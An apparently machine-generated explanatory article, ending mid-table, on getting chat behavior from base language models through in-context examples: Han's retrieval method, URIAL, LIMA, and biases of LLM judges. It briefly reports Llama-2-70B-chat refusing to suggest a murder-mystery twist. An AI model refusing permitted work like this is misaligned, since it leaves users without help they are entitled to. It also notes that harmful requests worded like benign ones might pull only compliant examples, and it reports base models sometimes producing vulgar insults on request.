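# In-Context Alignment: Getting Chat Behavior from Base Language Models with Retrieved Examples

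## How base models were turned into chat models before August 2023

In-context alignment gets a language model to answer users as a chat assistant would, without further training. The prompt contains a handful of example instructions with good answers, followed by the user's instruction, and the model continues in the same manner. "Alignment" here means only that the model's answers should fit what the user wants and avoid doing harm. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) tested the method in August 2023 on Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Until then, developers mostly got chat behavior by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

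### Base models

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. Its developers split a huge body of writing, mostly from the web, into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's weights to raise the probability it gives each token given the tokens before it. To generate text, a program picks the next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

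This procedure does not reward a model for answering the person who wrote the prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 returned three more requests for stories about other characters. Given a question about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. Han's explanation is that many web pages list related questions without answers, so more questions are a likely continuation.

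The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it occurs. The base model, GPT-3, answered the code question in about half of its attempts.

### Supervised fine-tuning and human feedback

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to instructions, and developers continue training the base model on this text with the same procedure as before. The model learns to imitate the answers. For InstructGPT, the fine-tuned version of GPT-3, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage.

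Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds people's preferences between answers. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and from their rankings on 33,000 prompts OpenAI trained a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, training fits the scores so that

$$P(\text{a contractor prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

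where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the SFT model on 31,000 further prompts so that its answers scored higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it had started. A model that has gone through SFT, RLHF or both in order to answer users is a chat model.

Fine-tuning took much less compute than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for the RLHF model, against 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day.) The human labor was harder to obtain than the compute. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the base GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

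### Examples in the prompt

A base model can also pick up a task from its prompt. Suppose the prompt is this:

```
sea: mer
bread: pain
window:
```

The most likely continuation is *fenêtre*, because the two finished lines show that a French translation follows each colon. This is in-context learning. It does not change the model's weights, so its effect ends when the prompt is removed. Each finished line is a demonstration. For chat behavior, a demonstration is an instruction and its answer. Giving the model the user's instruction without any demonstrations is called direct prompting, or zero-shot prompting.

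*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, allowed as many demonstrations as would fit in the model's context window (the most text it can process at once), typically 10 to 100. As model size increased, accuracy rose faster with demonstrations than without them.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers a possible explanation of why this works. Real documents are coherent, so a model that predicts them well has to infer from the early part of a document what kind of document it is. Given several demonstrations, it infers what they have in common and continues accordingly. The researchers reproduced the effect with small models on artificial data. They also reproduced two of its known drawbacks, which are that the order of the examples matters and that giving no examples sometimes works better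 than giving several. If the theory carries over to chat, a few answered questions should make the model treat its prompt as a document in which questions get answers.

That leaves the choice of demonstrations. A developer may own thousands, far more than a context window holds, and a retriever can select the ones closest to the user's instruction. Older retrievers such as BM25 look for shared words, giving more weight to rare ones, and so tend to miss a match between "getting a toddler to sleep" and "bedtime tips for small children." Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, built Contriever, the retriever that Han later used, to get past this. A neural network $f$ turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the score of a stored text $d$ for a query $q$ is the dot product of the two vectors:

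$$s(q,d) = \langle f(q), f(d) \rangle.$$

With vectors of two numbers, a query at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.74 with a text at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 with one at (0.1, 0.9), so the retriever returns the first text. The program encodes all the stored texts in advance, so a new query requires only one more encoding and a search for the highest scores.

Contriever was trained without human labels. It learned to give high scores to pairs of passages cut at random from the same document and low scores to pairs from different documents. On 11 of 15 test collections, it placed more of the relevant documents in the first 100 results than BM25 did.

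### Two assistants made by prompting

Ouyang and colleagues included a prompted base model among the systems they compared with InstructGPT. Co-authors Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida held a small competition to choose the prompt. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 looking for the two best prefixes for a user's instruction, and Almeida won with the prefix that led to the highest scores from the reward model. That prefix, which contained demonstrations, was then placed before every instruction in the test.

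The prefix helped GPT-3 a good deal. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with the prefix in 71%. The prefix also put GPT-3 about level with versions the team had fine-tuned on roughly a million examples from FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks. SFT on the contractors' demonstrations did better than the prefix, and RLHF did better still. But the 71% figure is for one prefix, found in two hours of searching, so it is weak evidence about prompting in general. The test instructions also came from customers of earlier InstructGPT models, which the team acknowledges probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

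A few months earlier, the AI company Anthropic had made a more ambitious attempt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used a 4,600-word prompt of 14 fictional conversations between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt quickly, before any tests existed. The team then tried it on base models with between 13 million and 52 billion weights.

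One test asked the model to favor the more helpful, honest or harmless answer in each of about 200 pairs. The prompt raised scores, and larger models did better with it. They improved even on harmlessness, although none of the 14 conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. On Python programming tasks, the prompt made small models worse and the two largest better.

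The team also collected about 6,000 comparisons from human raters. These don't measure how much the prompt added, because the researchers left out unprompted models, which would have been very unlikely to keep to the format of a dialogue. They instead compared the full prompt with a version containing a single conversation. Raters preferred the full prompt in 56% of cases for the 13-billion-parameter model and 53% for the 52-billion-parameter model, a small gain from 13 more conversations. This may partly reflect the raters, who also saw little difference between the two largest models. The researchers attributed that to hurried work by the raters.

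A long prompt takes up room in the context window, and the model has to process it again for every user. Askell and colleagues therefore tried to move its effect into the weights, by a procedure they named context distillation. They trained a copy of the model to minimize

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is other text, $p_0$ gives the original model's predictions with the prompt in place, and $p_\theta$ gives the copy's predictions without it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the copy's predictions are from the original model's. When it is zero, the copy behaves as if the prompt were always there.

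Distilling a prompt into a model differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. The paper illustrates the difference with counting. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 will predict 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the same list will learn to predict counting with high confidence, but it won't predict that a new text starts at 64. In the human comparisons, raters preferred the prompted model to its distilled copy about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost something. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) describes a family of later methods that train a model to reproduce, without some helpful context, its behavior with that context.

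Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to be enough. They worried that a prompted model might only imitate some blend of its training data, and so appear honest while falsely implying, for instance, that it could book a flight.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

If a few conversations in a prompt can do this much, fine-tuning may need little data too. Zhou, Liu and colleagues argued this in *LIMA* (May 2023), based on what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. They wrote, "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining," the first stage of training, which produces the base model. Alignment then teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users." On this view, fine-tuning mainly teaches a style, so a rather small set of examples should be enough.

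"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's predecessor to Llama 2, on 1,000 examples without RLHF. The examples included 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200. The questions varied widely, but all the answers were in the style of a helpful assistant.

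Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's answer to be at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size that the team had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

Smaller experiments supported this conclusion. Increasing the training data up to 16-fold did not improve a 7-billion-parameter model, but more varied questions and better answers did. Adding 30 dialogues to the 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in longer conversations from 45% to 76%. So few dialogues probably taught the model how a conversation goes rather than much about the world.

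Still, the experiment supports the corollary better than the hypothesis. It shows that 1,000 good examples do much to produce answers that people like, but not what changed inside the model, and a preference vote on open-ended prompts is the kind of test on which style counts most. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and the authors concede that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often lead to a poor answer. Later work, such as *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), tests the hypothesis more directly.

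### Language models as judges

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so much of the research on in-context alignment instead uses a model judge, a strong language model such as GPT-4 that evaluates other models' answers. Usually the judge receives the user's question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks that model's answer over a fixed reference model's. The judge can also score a single answer, though such scores may shift when researchers change the judge.

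*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It also measured the errors LLM judges make.

One weakness is that a judge's verdict can depend on the order of the answers. The team showed judges two similar answers and then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. In 30% it picked whichever answer came first, and in 5% whichever came second. Two weaker judges did worse. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. The standard remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

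A judge model's preference for longer answers is harder to correct for. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time. Judge models are also known to prefer a confident tone even when the content is wrong, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). Both biases matter for in-context alignment because demonstrations set the length and tone of the answers that follow, so they can raise a win rate through length or tone alone.

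An LLM judge is also unreliable at checking facts. On ten math questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. When it was given a reference solution, it did so in 3. Zheng and colleagues also suspected that judges favor their own answers, but had too little data to determine whether they do.

Newer judges still have these problems. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, found that order and length still swayed them and that they tended to favor their own output. However, the direction of the length bias now varies by judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred expanded versions of an answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and a Claude model leaned toward the shorter one, so researchers have to test the particular judge they use.

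## Han's experiment of August 2023

Askell and colleagues had put the same 14 conversations before every question. Han instead used a retriever to pick demonstrations for each question from a store of 9,716. The model was the base version of Llama 2, mostly in its 13-billion-parameter size.

### How the method builds a prompt

One line sums up the method:

$$r \sim \pi_\theta(R(p; D), p).$$

Here $D$ is the store of instructions with their answers, $p$ is the user's instruction, and $R(p; D)$ is the small set of examples the retriever selects for it. The symbol $\sim$ means that the answer $r$ is drawn at random from $\pi_\theta$, the probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to possible continuations. In this method $D$ affects the answer only through the prompt, whereas supervised fine-tuning on $D$ would change $\theta$.

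The instructions came from a collection named OASST1. More than 13,500 volunteers worked on it through a website, writing both the user's and the assistant's messages and ranking the replies (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). Han kept only the opening message of each conversation and paired it with a single answer from GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new answers were more consistent in style than the volunteers' replies and showed fewer traces of the longer conversations those replies came from.

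For each user instruction, the retriever Contriever ranks the stored instructions by similarity, ignoring their answers. A program then fills the prompt:

```
chosen = []
for example in store, most similar first:
    if example is longer than 500 tokens: skip it
    if chosen + example is longer than 3,000 tokens: stop
    add example to chosen
prompt = chosen in reverse order + user's instruction
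```

Llama 2 has a context window of 4,096 tokens, so the examples leave about 1,000 for the answer. No example is longer than 500 tokens, so at least six fit. The average prompt held 9.4 examples of roughly 300 tokens each. Reversing their order puts the most similar example last, right before the user's instruction.

Each example consists of "Question:" followed by the stored instruction, then "Here's an example answer:" followed by its answer. The user's instruction comes last in the same format, but the text ends after "Here's an example answer:", so the most likely continuation is an answer.

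The model then generates text at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature $t$, the program raises each token's probability to the power $1/t$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.7 slightly favors likelier tokens. If the choice is between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%, for example, they change to about 64% and 36%.

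Generation ends after 1,000 tokens, at the end-of-text token, or when the model writes "Question:" on a new line. The last rule matters because a base model that has picked up the question-and-answer pattern will write another question after its answer.

### A poem about the periodic table

One of Han's examples is a request for a poem to help someone remember the first ten elements, with a line for each. The request comes from *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which prints it with a human annotator's answer as a sample of the data for fine-tuning Meta's chat model.

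Of the five stored instructions that Contriever ranked highest, one asks for the elements with the highest boiling points. The other four ask for poems about a "silly king Elon," an angry banana, infinity, and a group of friends who explode while buying bread. None of the five asks for a poem on the subject the user requested. If the published list is in order of similarity, the question about boiling points came directly before the user's request in the prompt.

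Han generated four answers with each model and printed one success and one failure from each. The 13B model's success has a couplet for each element, starting with "Hydrogen - The lightest of all, / Hydrogen - It's the key to waterfall." Its failure is a bare list of the ten names. The 70B model's success has one line per element, and its failure leaves out neon.

The 13B model's success is impressive for a base model, though the standard for success was lenient. The request was for one line per element, but the model's poem has two and wrongly calls boron a metal. The annotator's poem covers the ten elements in ten rhyming lines.

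### Results against text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT

For the main test, Han used the 300 test prompts from LIMA. Zhou and colleagues had written 230 of them and taken the other 70 from a Reddit forum. Han checked that none overlapped with OASST1, then generated five answers to each prompt, or 1,500 per model. GPT-4 compared these answers with answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

The judge's instructions came from *Vicuna* (2023), in which the academic group LMSYS announced a chatbot fine-tuned from LLaMA. GPT-4 receives both answers in one prompt and scores each out of ten, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. LMSYS warned that this method was "not yet a rigorous approach."

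The table gives wins, draws and losses in percent. The ± figures presumably show the variation between the five sets of answers.

| Model | Against text-davinci-003 | Against ChatGPT (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, direct prompting | 11.4 ± 2.6 / 0.3 / 88.3 | not tested |
| Guanaco 7B | 70.1 ± 1.7 / 2.2 / 27.7 | not tested |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 75.3 ± 0.9 / 0.5 / 24.2 | not tested |
| Guanaco 13B | 76.9 ± 0.8 / 2.3 / 20.8 | 18.3 / 14.0 / 67.7 |
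| Llama 2 13B, retrieved examples | 78.4 ± 2.2 / 4.9 / 16.7 | 16.3 / 21.7 / 62.0 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 84.1 ± 2.1 / 0.5 / 15.4 | 30.7 / 27.3 / 42.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, retrieved examples | 88.5 ± 0.7 / 4.7 / 6.7 | 19.0 / 34.7 / 46.3 |

Guanaco is a family of chat models that other researchers made by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Llama-2-chat is Meta's chat version of Llama 2, trained with both SFT and RLHF.

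Retrieved examples raised the win rate of the 13B base model from 11.4% to 78.4%. That is about level with Guanaco 13B, since the 1.5-point gap between them is within the variation between sets of answers. Llama-2-chat 13B was 5.7 points ahead.

The 70B model did best, at 88.5%. But Han, who had limited computing resources, reported no results for the 70B base model without examples or for the 70B chat model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the examples added at that size. The starting point of 11.4% could also change with the settings used to choose tokens. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, that with the right settings a base model can follow instructions reasonably well without examples.

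ChatGPT was a much stronger opponent. Han counted wins and draws together here, which gives 32.3% for Guanaco 13B, 38.0% for the prompted 13B model and 58.0% for Llama-2-chat 13B. Guanaco won slightly more often than the prompted model but drew less often. The 70B model won or drew 53.7% of its comparisons with ChatGPT but won only 19.0%, while Llama-2-chat 13B, with less than a fifth as many parameters, won 30.7%.

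ChatGPT's own model had written the demonstrations, so the prompted models' answers may have resembled ChatGPT's, which could explain some of the draws. It can't explain all of them, because Llama-2-chat 13B, whose example answers came mostly from Meta's annotators, drew even more often than the prompted 13B model. The sample was also smaller. The percentages fit exactly 300 comparisons per model, which suggests one answer per prompt instead of five.

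### How much the choice of examples matters

Han also replaced the retrieved examples with random ones from the same store, and the 13B model's win rate was 62.9%. Random examples therefore accounted for 51.5 of the 67 points gained, and relevance added the other 15.5.

Han concluded that examples should suit the particular question. This is a reasonable conclusion from a 15-point drop, but more than three-quarters of the improvement came from examples picked without regard to the question. Such examples can show the model that questions in this document get answers, and roughly how long and polite those answers are, but they can rarely help with the subject of the question.

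Even the 15.5 points may partly reflect the language of the examples rather than their relevance. According to the dataset's description, 71,956 of OpenAssistant's 161,443 messages are in English and 43,061 are in Spanish. Han does not state whether the 9,716 prompts were all in English. If they weren't, a random draw would often have put Spanish or Russian examples before an English question. Contriever, in the monolingual version used here, would probably have done so less often. The number of examples does not explain the difference, since the random prompts had slightly more of them, 10.8 on average.

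Retrieved examples can also supply content. If the store contains a question close to the user's, the prompt will include GPT-3.5-turbo's answer to it, and the base model can copy facts from that answer as well as its style. Checking for overlap between the test prompts and the store doesn't rule this out, because the answers to different questions can share much of their content.

Han also tested the 13B version of Llama 1, whose win rate with retrieved examples was only 36.7%. Its context window is half as long as Llama 2's, so Han allowed just 1,000 tokens of examples, and an average of 3.2 fit. The test therefore changed both the model and the number of examples. Touvron and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 1 13B on 1 trillion. They report scores of 54.8 for Llama 2 and 46.9 for Llama 1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. On math problems, the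 scores were 28.7 and 10.9.

Han suggested both the shorter context and the less extensive pretraining as possible causes. Running Llama 2 with three examples would have separated them. A run of Llama 1 with no examples would also have shown how much the 3.2 examples improved that model.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Of Han's results, the near tie with Guanaco 13B most suggests that prompting can replace fine-tuning, but it is a weak comparison. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) made Guanaco to demonstrate *QLoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that saves memory by compressing the base model's weights to 4 bits each and training only a small set of added weights. They fine-tuned Llama 1 on 9,209 conversations from OASST1, using the highest-ranked volunteer reply at each turn.

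So the prompted model had the better base model, and its examples contained answers written by GPT-3.5-turbo, while Guanaco was trained on answers written by volunteers. Guanaco's training data also consisted of whole conversations, but the test used single questions. A fair comparison would fine-tune Llama 2 13B on the same 9,716 pairs that the retriever searched.

Han's results include two pairs of systems with the same base model, and fine-tuning comes out ahead in both. With Llama 1 13B, Guanaco scored 76.9% against text-davinci-003, while the model prompted with retrieved examples scored 36.7%. This comparison is unfair to prompting, because the prompt had room for only about three examples. With Llama 2 13B, the chat model scored 84.1% and the prompted model 78.4%, and the gap was wider against ChatGPT. Meta's fine-tuning was far more extensive than anything a small group could afford,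 so prompting got surprisingly close at almost no cost. Still, neither pair supports the idea that examples in the prompt do as well as fine-tuning.

Han also compared how much alignment data the methods used, giving 9.4 examples for the prompted models, about 9,000 for Guanaco and an estimated 3 million for Llama-2-chat. These numbers measure different things. The 3 million consists almost entirely of choices between two answers, which Meta used to train reward models. Of the 2.9 million choices that Touvron and colleagues list, about half came from public datasets, including more than a million from Stack Exchange. Meta's own annotators and vendors supplied 27,540 written examples for SFT. The 9.4 is the average for a single question, and the retriever needs all 9,716 pairs to choose from. OpenAI had already fine-tuned the model that wrote the answers in those pairs.

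That last point limits what the experiment can prove about alignment without fine-tuning. The base model needed no further training, but it imitated a chat model that had received a lot of it. Askell and colleagues had shown earlier that people can write useful demonstrations. Han did not test Llama 2 with OASST1's human answers, leaving that for future work.

Another uncertainty is that GPT-4, not people, rated the answers. There is some reason to trust GPT-4 on LIMA's test prompts. In 50 comparisons, Zhou and colleagues found 78% agreement between GPT-4 and crowd workers, against 82% among the crowd workers. But Dettmers and colleagues found much weaker agreement on individual answers to 80 other prompts. Their human raters ranked Guanaco 7B third of eight systems, while GPT-4 ranked it last.

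Han does not say whether GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, which is the usual way to counter its bias toward the answer shown first. If it used only one order, the ranking of the models is probably more reliable than their exact win rates, because all of them were compared against the same opponent.

### A request for insults

Han's other printed example was a request for a brutal "roast" of the user, with swearing. This prompt also came from Touvron and colleagues, whose annotator had declined the request and offered constructive feedback instead.

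The base models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. In one answer the 13B model apologized that it was "not allowed to use swear words," and in another it called the user stupid. The 70B model refused politely in one answer and produced a long, vulgar tirade in another.

Han conjectured that the model's behavior was inconsistent because its retrieved examples mixed refusals with normal answers. GPT-3.5-turbo had refused the top two instructions, which asked for a dirty joke and for the materials and steps needed to curse a person. It had normally answered the next three, which asked it to talk like a cat, to invent a character with superpowers and to act as a Linux terminal. Han thought a larger store of examples with finer distinctions might fix the problem.

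This is plausible, and it fits the theory of Xie and colleagues that a model infers from its examples what kind of document it is continuing, but Han did not test it. One test would be to generate many answers with only refusals in the prompt, and many with none, to see whether the mixture matters. Answers normally vary somewhat at a temperature of 0.7 anyway, and four answers per model are too few to estimate how often each model refuses.

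The example also shows a risk in choosing demonstrations by similarity. The cat, the character and the terminal have little to do with insults, but all three instructions contain the words "I want you to," as does the request for a roast, so Contriever may have matched the phrasing. If so, a dangerous request worded like harmless ones could receive only helpful answers as examples. This might have shown up on LIMA's 30 sensitive prompts, but Han did not report results on them separately or run a safety benchmark.

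### Claimed advantages and open questions

Han argued that in-context alignment has practical advantages even where fine-tuning gives better answers. A company that wants assistants in several styles would normally fine-tune a model for each style and decide in advance how many servers should run each model. With in-context alignment, every server runs the same base model, and requests for different styles can share a batch.

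These savings require extra computation for every question, because the examples take up almost three-quarters of Llama 2's context window. A developer can store the processed form of a fixed prompt and reuse it. But Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that retrieved examples change with every question, so the model has to process them each time. Whether the method saves money overall depends on how many questions the model answers in each style, and Han gives no measurements of cost or speed.

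Another proposed use is research on pretraining. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during pretraining. They could give each checkpoint the same examples to test how well it follows instructions without fine-tuning it first, and perhaps find out when the knowledge behind that ability appears. This seems the most promising suggestion because it needs only a consistent test, not the best possible answers.

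The method also makes part of the model's behavior easier to inspect. When an answer is bad, a developer can look up the examples retrieved for it, as Han did with the roast, and may find unsuitable data or a subject that the store doesn't cover. The developer can't tell from the list which example affected the answer, but can remove one and run the prompt again, which takes far less time than another round of fine-tuning.

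Han left open how to handle multi-turn conversations and instructions that come with long documents, both of which would leave less room in the prompt for examples. Another open question was whether developers could combine in-context alignment with RLHF, or do something like RLHF in the prompt. The experiments compared retrieved examples only with random ones, and nobody had yet tested whether using the same few carefully written examples for every question would make the retriever unnecessary.

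## URIAL and later comparisons with fine-tuned models

In December 2023, Lin and colleagues tried using the same few examples for every question, which Han had not done. They named the method URIAL, for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment." Its prompt contains three demonstrations and a system prompt, a general instruction about how the assistant should behave. Together they take up 1,011 tokens, about a third of the space Han reserved for retrieved examples, and need processing only once.

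### Three fixed examples

The system prompt, adapted from the one for Llama-2-chat, specifies detailed, well-structured answers in an engaging tone and allows the assistant to decline controversial topics. The demonstrations answer three questions: what the common types of renewable energy are, how a detective can get a suspect to confess without violating their rights, and how best to torture a friend who stole money.

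The researchers wrote the answers to resemble ChatGPT's. URIAL's answer to the energy question opens with a greeting, describes five sources in a numbered list instead of just naming them, and closes with a summary and an offer of more help. The answer to the torture question is a refusal that offers some sympathy and advises reporting any crime to the authorities.

To test the method, Lin and colleagues put together a benchmark of 1,000 instructions, 200 of them for safety. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored safety. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, with the last column averaging the five scores other than safety:

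| Method | Average | Safety | Average without safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 2.90 | 1.57 | 3.16 |
| Three plain examples | 3.18 | 1.97 | 3.42 |
| Three retrieved examples | 3.72 | 2.17 | 4.03 |
| URIAL | 4.33 | 4.29 | 4.34 |
| Llama-2-chat | 4.47 | 5.00 | 4.36 |

URIAL leads retrieval by 0.61 points overall. Excluding safety, the lead is about 0.3, and URIAL is level with the chat model. The safety gap is weak evidence against retrieval, because the retrieval prompt had neither a system prompt nor URIAL's example of a refusal. Engagement is the largest part of the remaining gap (4.02 for retrieval, 4.65 for URIAL), and friendly greetings in the demonstrations would naturally raise that score.

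The baseline also differed from Han's method in that it retrieved three examples instead of about nine, from 800,000 pairs in two other collections. *RIDE* (Hua, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger gap on Llama-2-7B, 3.38 for retrieval and 4.15 for URIAL, but its retriever apparently also returned examples in their original style. A fairer test would restyle the retrieved examples as Lin and colleagues restyled theirs, and add the same system prompt.

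With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than fine-tuning. It averaged 4.63 on Mistral-7B, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version, and 4.74 on Llama-2-70B, compared with 4.67 for the chat model. Human raters compared answers to 100 of the instructions and called a tie in 71% of the Mistral comparisons and 75% of the Llama ones. In the rest, they preferred URIAL about twice as often as the fine-tuned model.

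The chat models may have been at a disadvantage because they ran with their recommended system prompts, which can make them too cautious. For example, Llama-2-70B-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) checked this in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, using 200 of the same instructions and GPT-4o as the judge. Prompted Llama-2-70B still beat the chat model, with or without the latter's system prompt, but the chat models won at 7B and 13B.

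### Results on MT-Bench

Zhao and colleagues then tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, where GPT-4 scores both answers from 1 to 10. They compared nine base models with their official chat versions. The base models included that of GPT-4, which OpenAI made available to them for research. The table shows six of the nine.

| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, chat model | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, chat model |
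|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the fine-tuned model on the first answer only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the two models on which Lin and colleagues had reported wins. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the chat model's first-answer score rose by 1.6 points, while URIAL's rose by 0.1. This suggests that URIAL's wins did not last because Meta's fine-tuning improved far more than the answers a fixed prompt could get from the base model.

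The follow-up answers were worse with URIAL in all nine cases, and GPT-4 had the widest gap. Zhao and colleagues suspected this was because every demonstration in the prompt ended after one answer. They had GPT-4o add a follow-up question and answer to each example, which raised the follow-up score of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three other two-turn examples under a separate heading raised it to 6.71, closing more than half of the gap to the chat model's 7.73. Mistral-7B-v0.2 improved less, from 5.55 to 6.31, and six added examples worked no better than three. LIMA's 30 training dialogues had fixed a similar weakness in a fine-tuned model.

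### More examples, and fine-tuning on the same examples

By 2024 some base models had context windows of 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, enough for dozens or hundreds of demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues filled these windows with random examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions and answers generated with GPT-4-Turbo. Scores for first answers rose until the prompt held between 10 and 30 examples, then leveled off. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse with more than 100. As the researchers added single-turn examples, scores for follow-up answers fell below those of the base model with no examples.

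Adding carefully chosen examples helped more than adding random ones. The researchers tried each of 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth demonstration, kept the one that gave the best MT-Bench score, and repeated the search for a fifth and sixth. The fourth example alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, and the next two brought it to 7.81, still short of the chat model's 8.27. The search used the test questions, so some of this gain may not carry over to other questions. On a different benchmark, the fourth example raised Llama's win rate from 7.3% to 8.6% but lowered Mistral's from 8.2% to 7.5%.

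The most informative experiment used the same examples for prompting and for SFT, a comparison that Han's experiment lacked. On first answers, the two methods were about equal for Mistral-7B-v0.2 with up to 50 examples. Beyond that, SFT kept improving and prompting did not. With 3 to 30 examples, Llama-3.1-8B did better with prompting than with SFT, which needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompted score. So if a developer has only a few dozen good examples, putting them in the prompt is a reasonable choice.

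SFT was clearly better on follow-up questions, even though its training examples also had only one turn. Demonstrations in a prompt seem to make the model treat each question as the start of a new exchange, while fine-tuning on the same text does not. Data quality mattered for both methods, since examples from Evol-Instruct, an older collection, gave lower scores whether they were used in the prompt or for training.

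### How much a base model can do without examples

The settings used to pick tokens mattered almost as much as the examples. URIAL's published code always picks the most likely token (a temperature of 0) and applies a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. With these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 on first answers with no examples and 6.99 with URIAL. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 6.25 and 6.95. At higher temperatures, the base model without examples did much worse, while the chat model scored about the same at every setting.

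Han's 11.4% baseline might therefore have been higher at a temperature below 0.7. But Zhao and colleagues did not test this on Llama 2 13B, and there is some evidence that Llama 2 needs examples more than the newer models do. Huang and colleagues ran the same 13B model at a temperature of 0, and it averaged 2.05 out of 5 with only the instruction and 4.46 with URIAL. Lin and colleagues ran the 7B model at the same temperature with a mild repetition penalty, and it still gained 1.4 points from URIAL. Han's baseline may well have been too low, but the examples probably account for most of the improvement.

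### Which parts of the prompt matter

Huang and colleagues removed URIAL's components one at a time. "Format" here means the headings and symbols that mark where a question or answer begins. The scores are averages out of 5 for base Llama 2.

| Prompt contains | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user's instruction | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |
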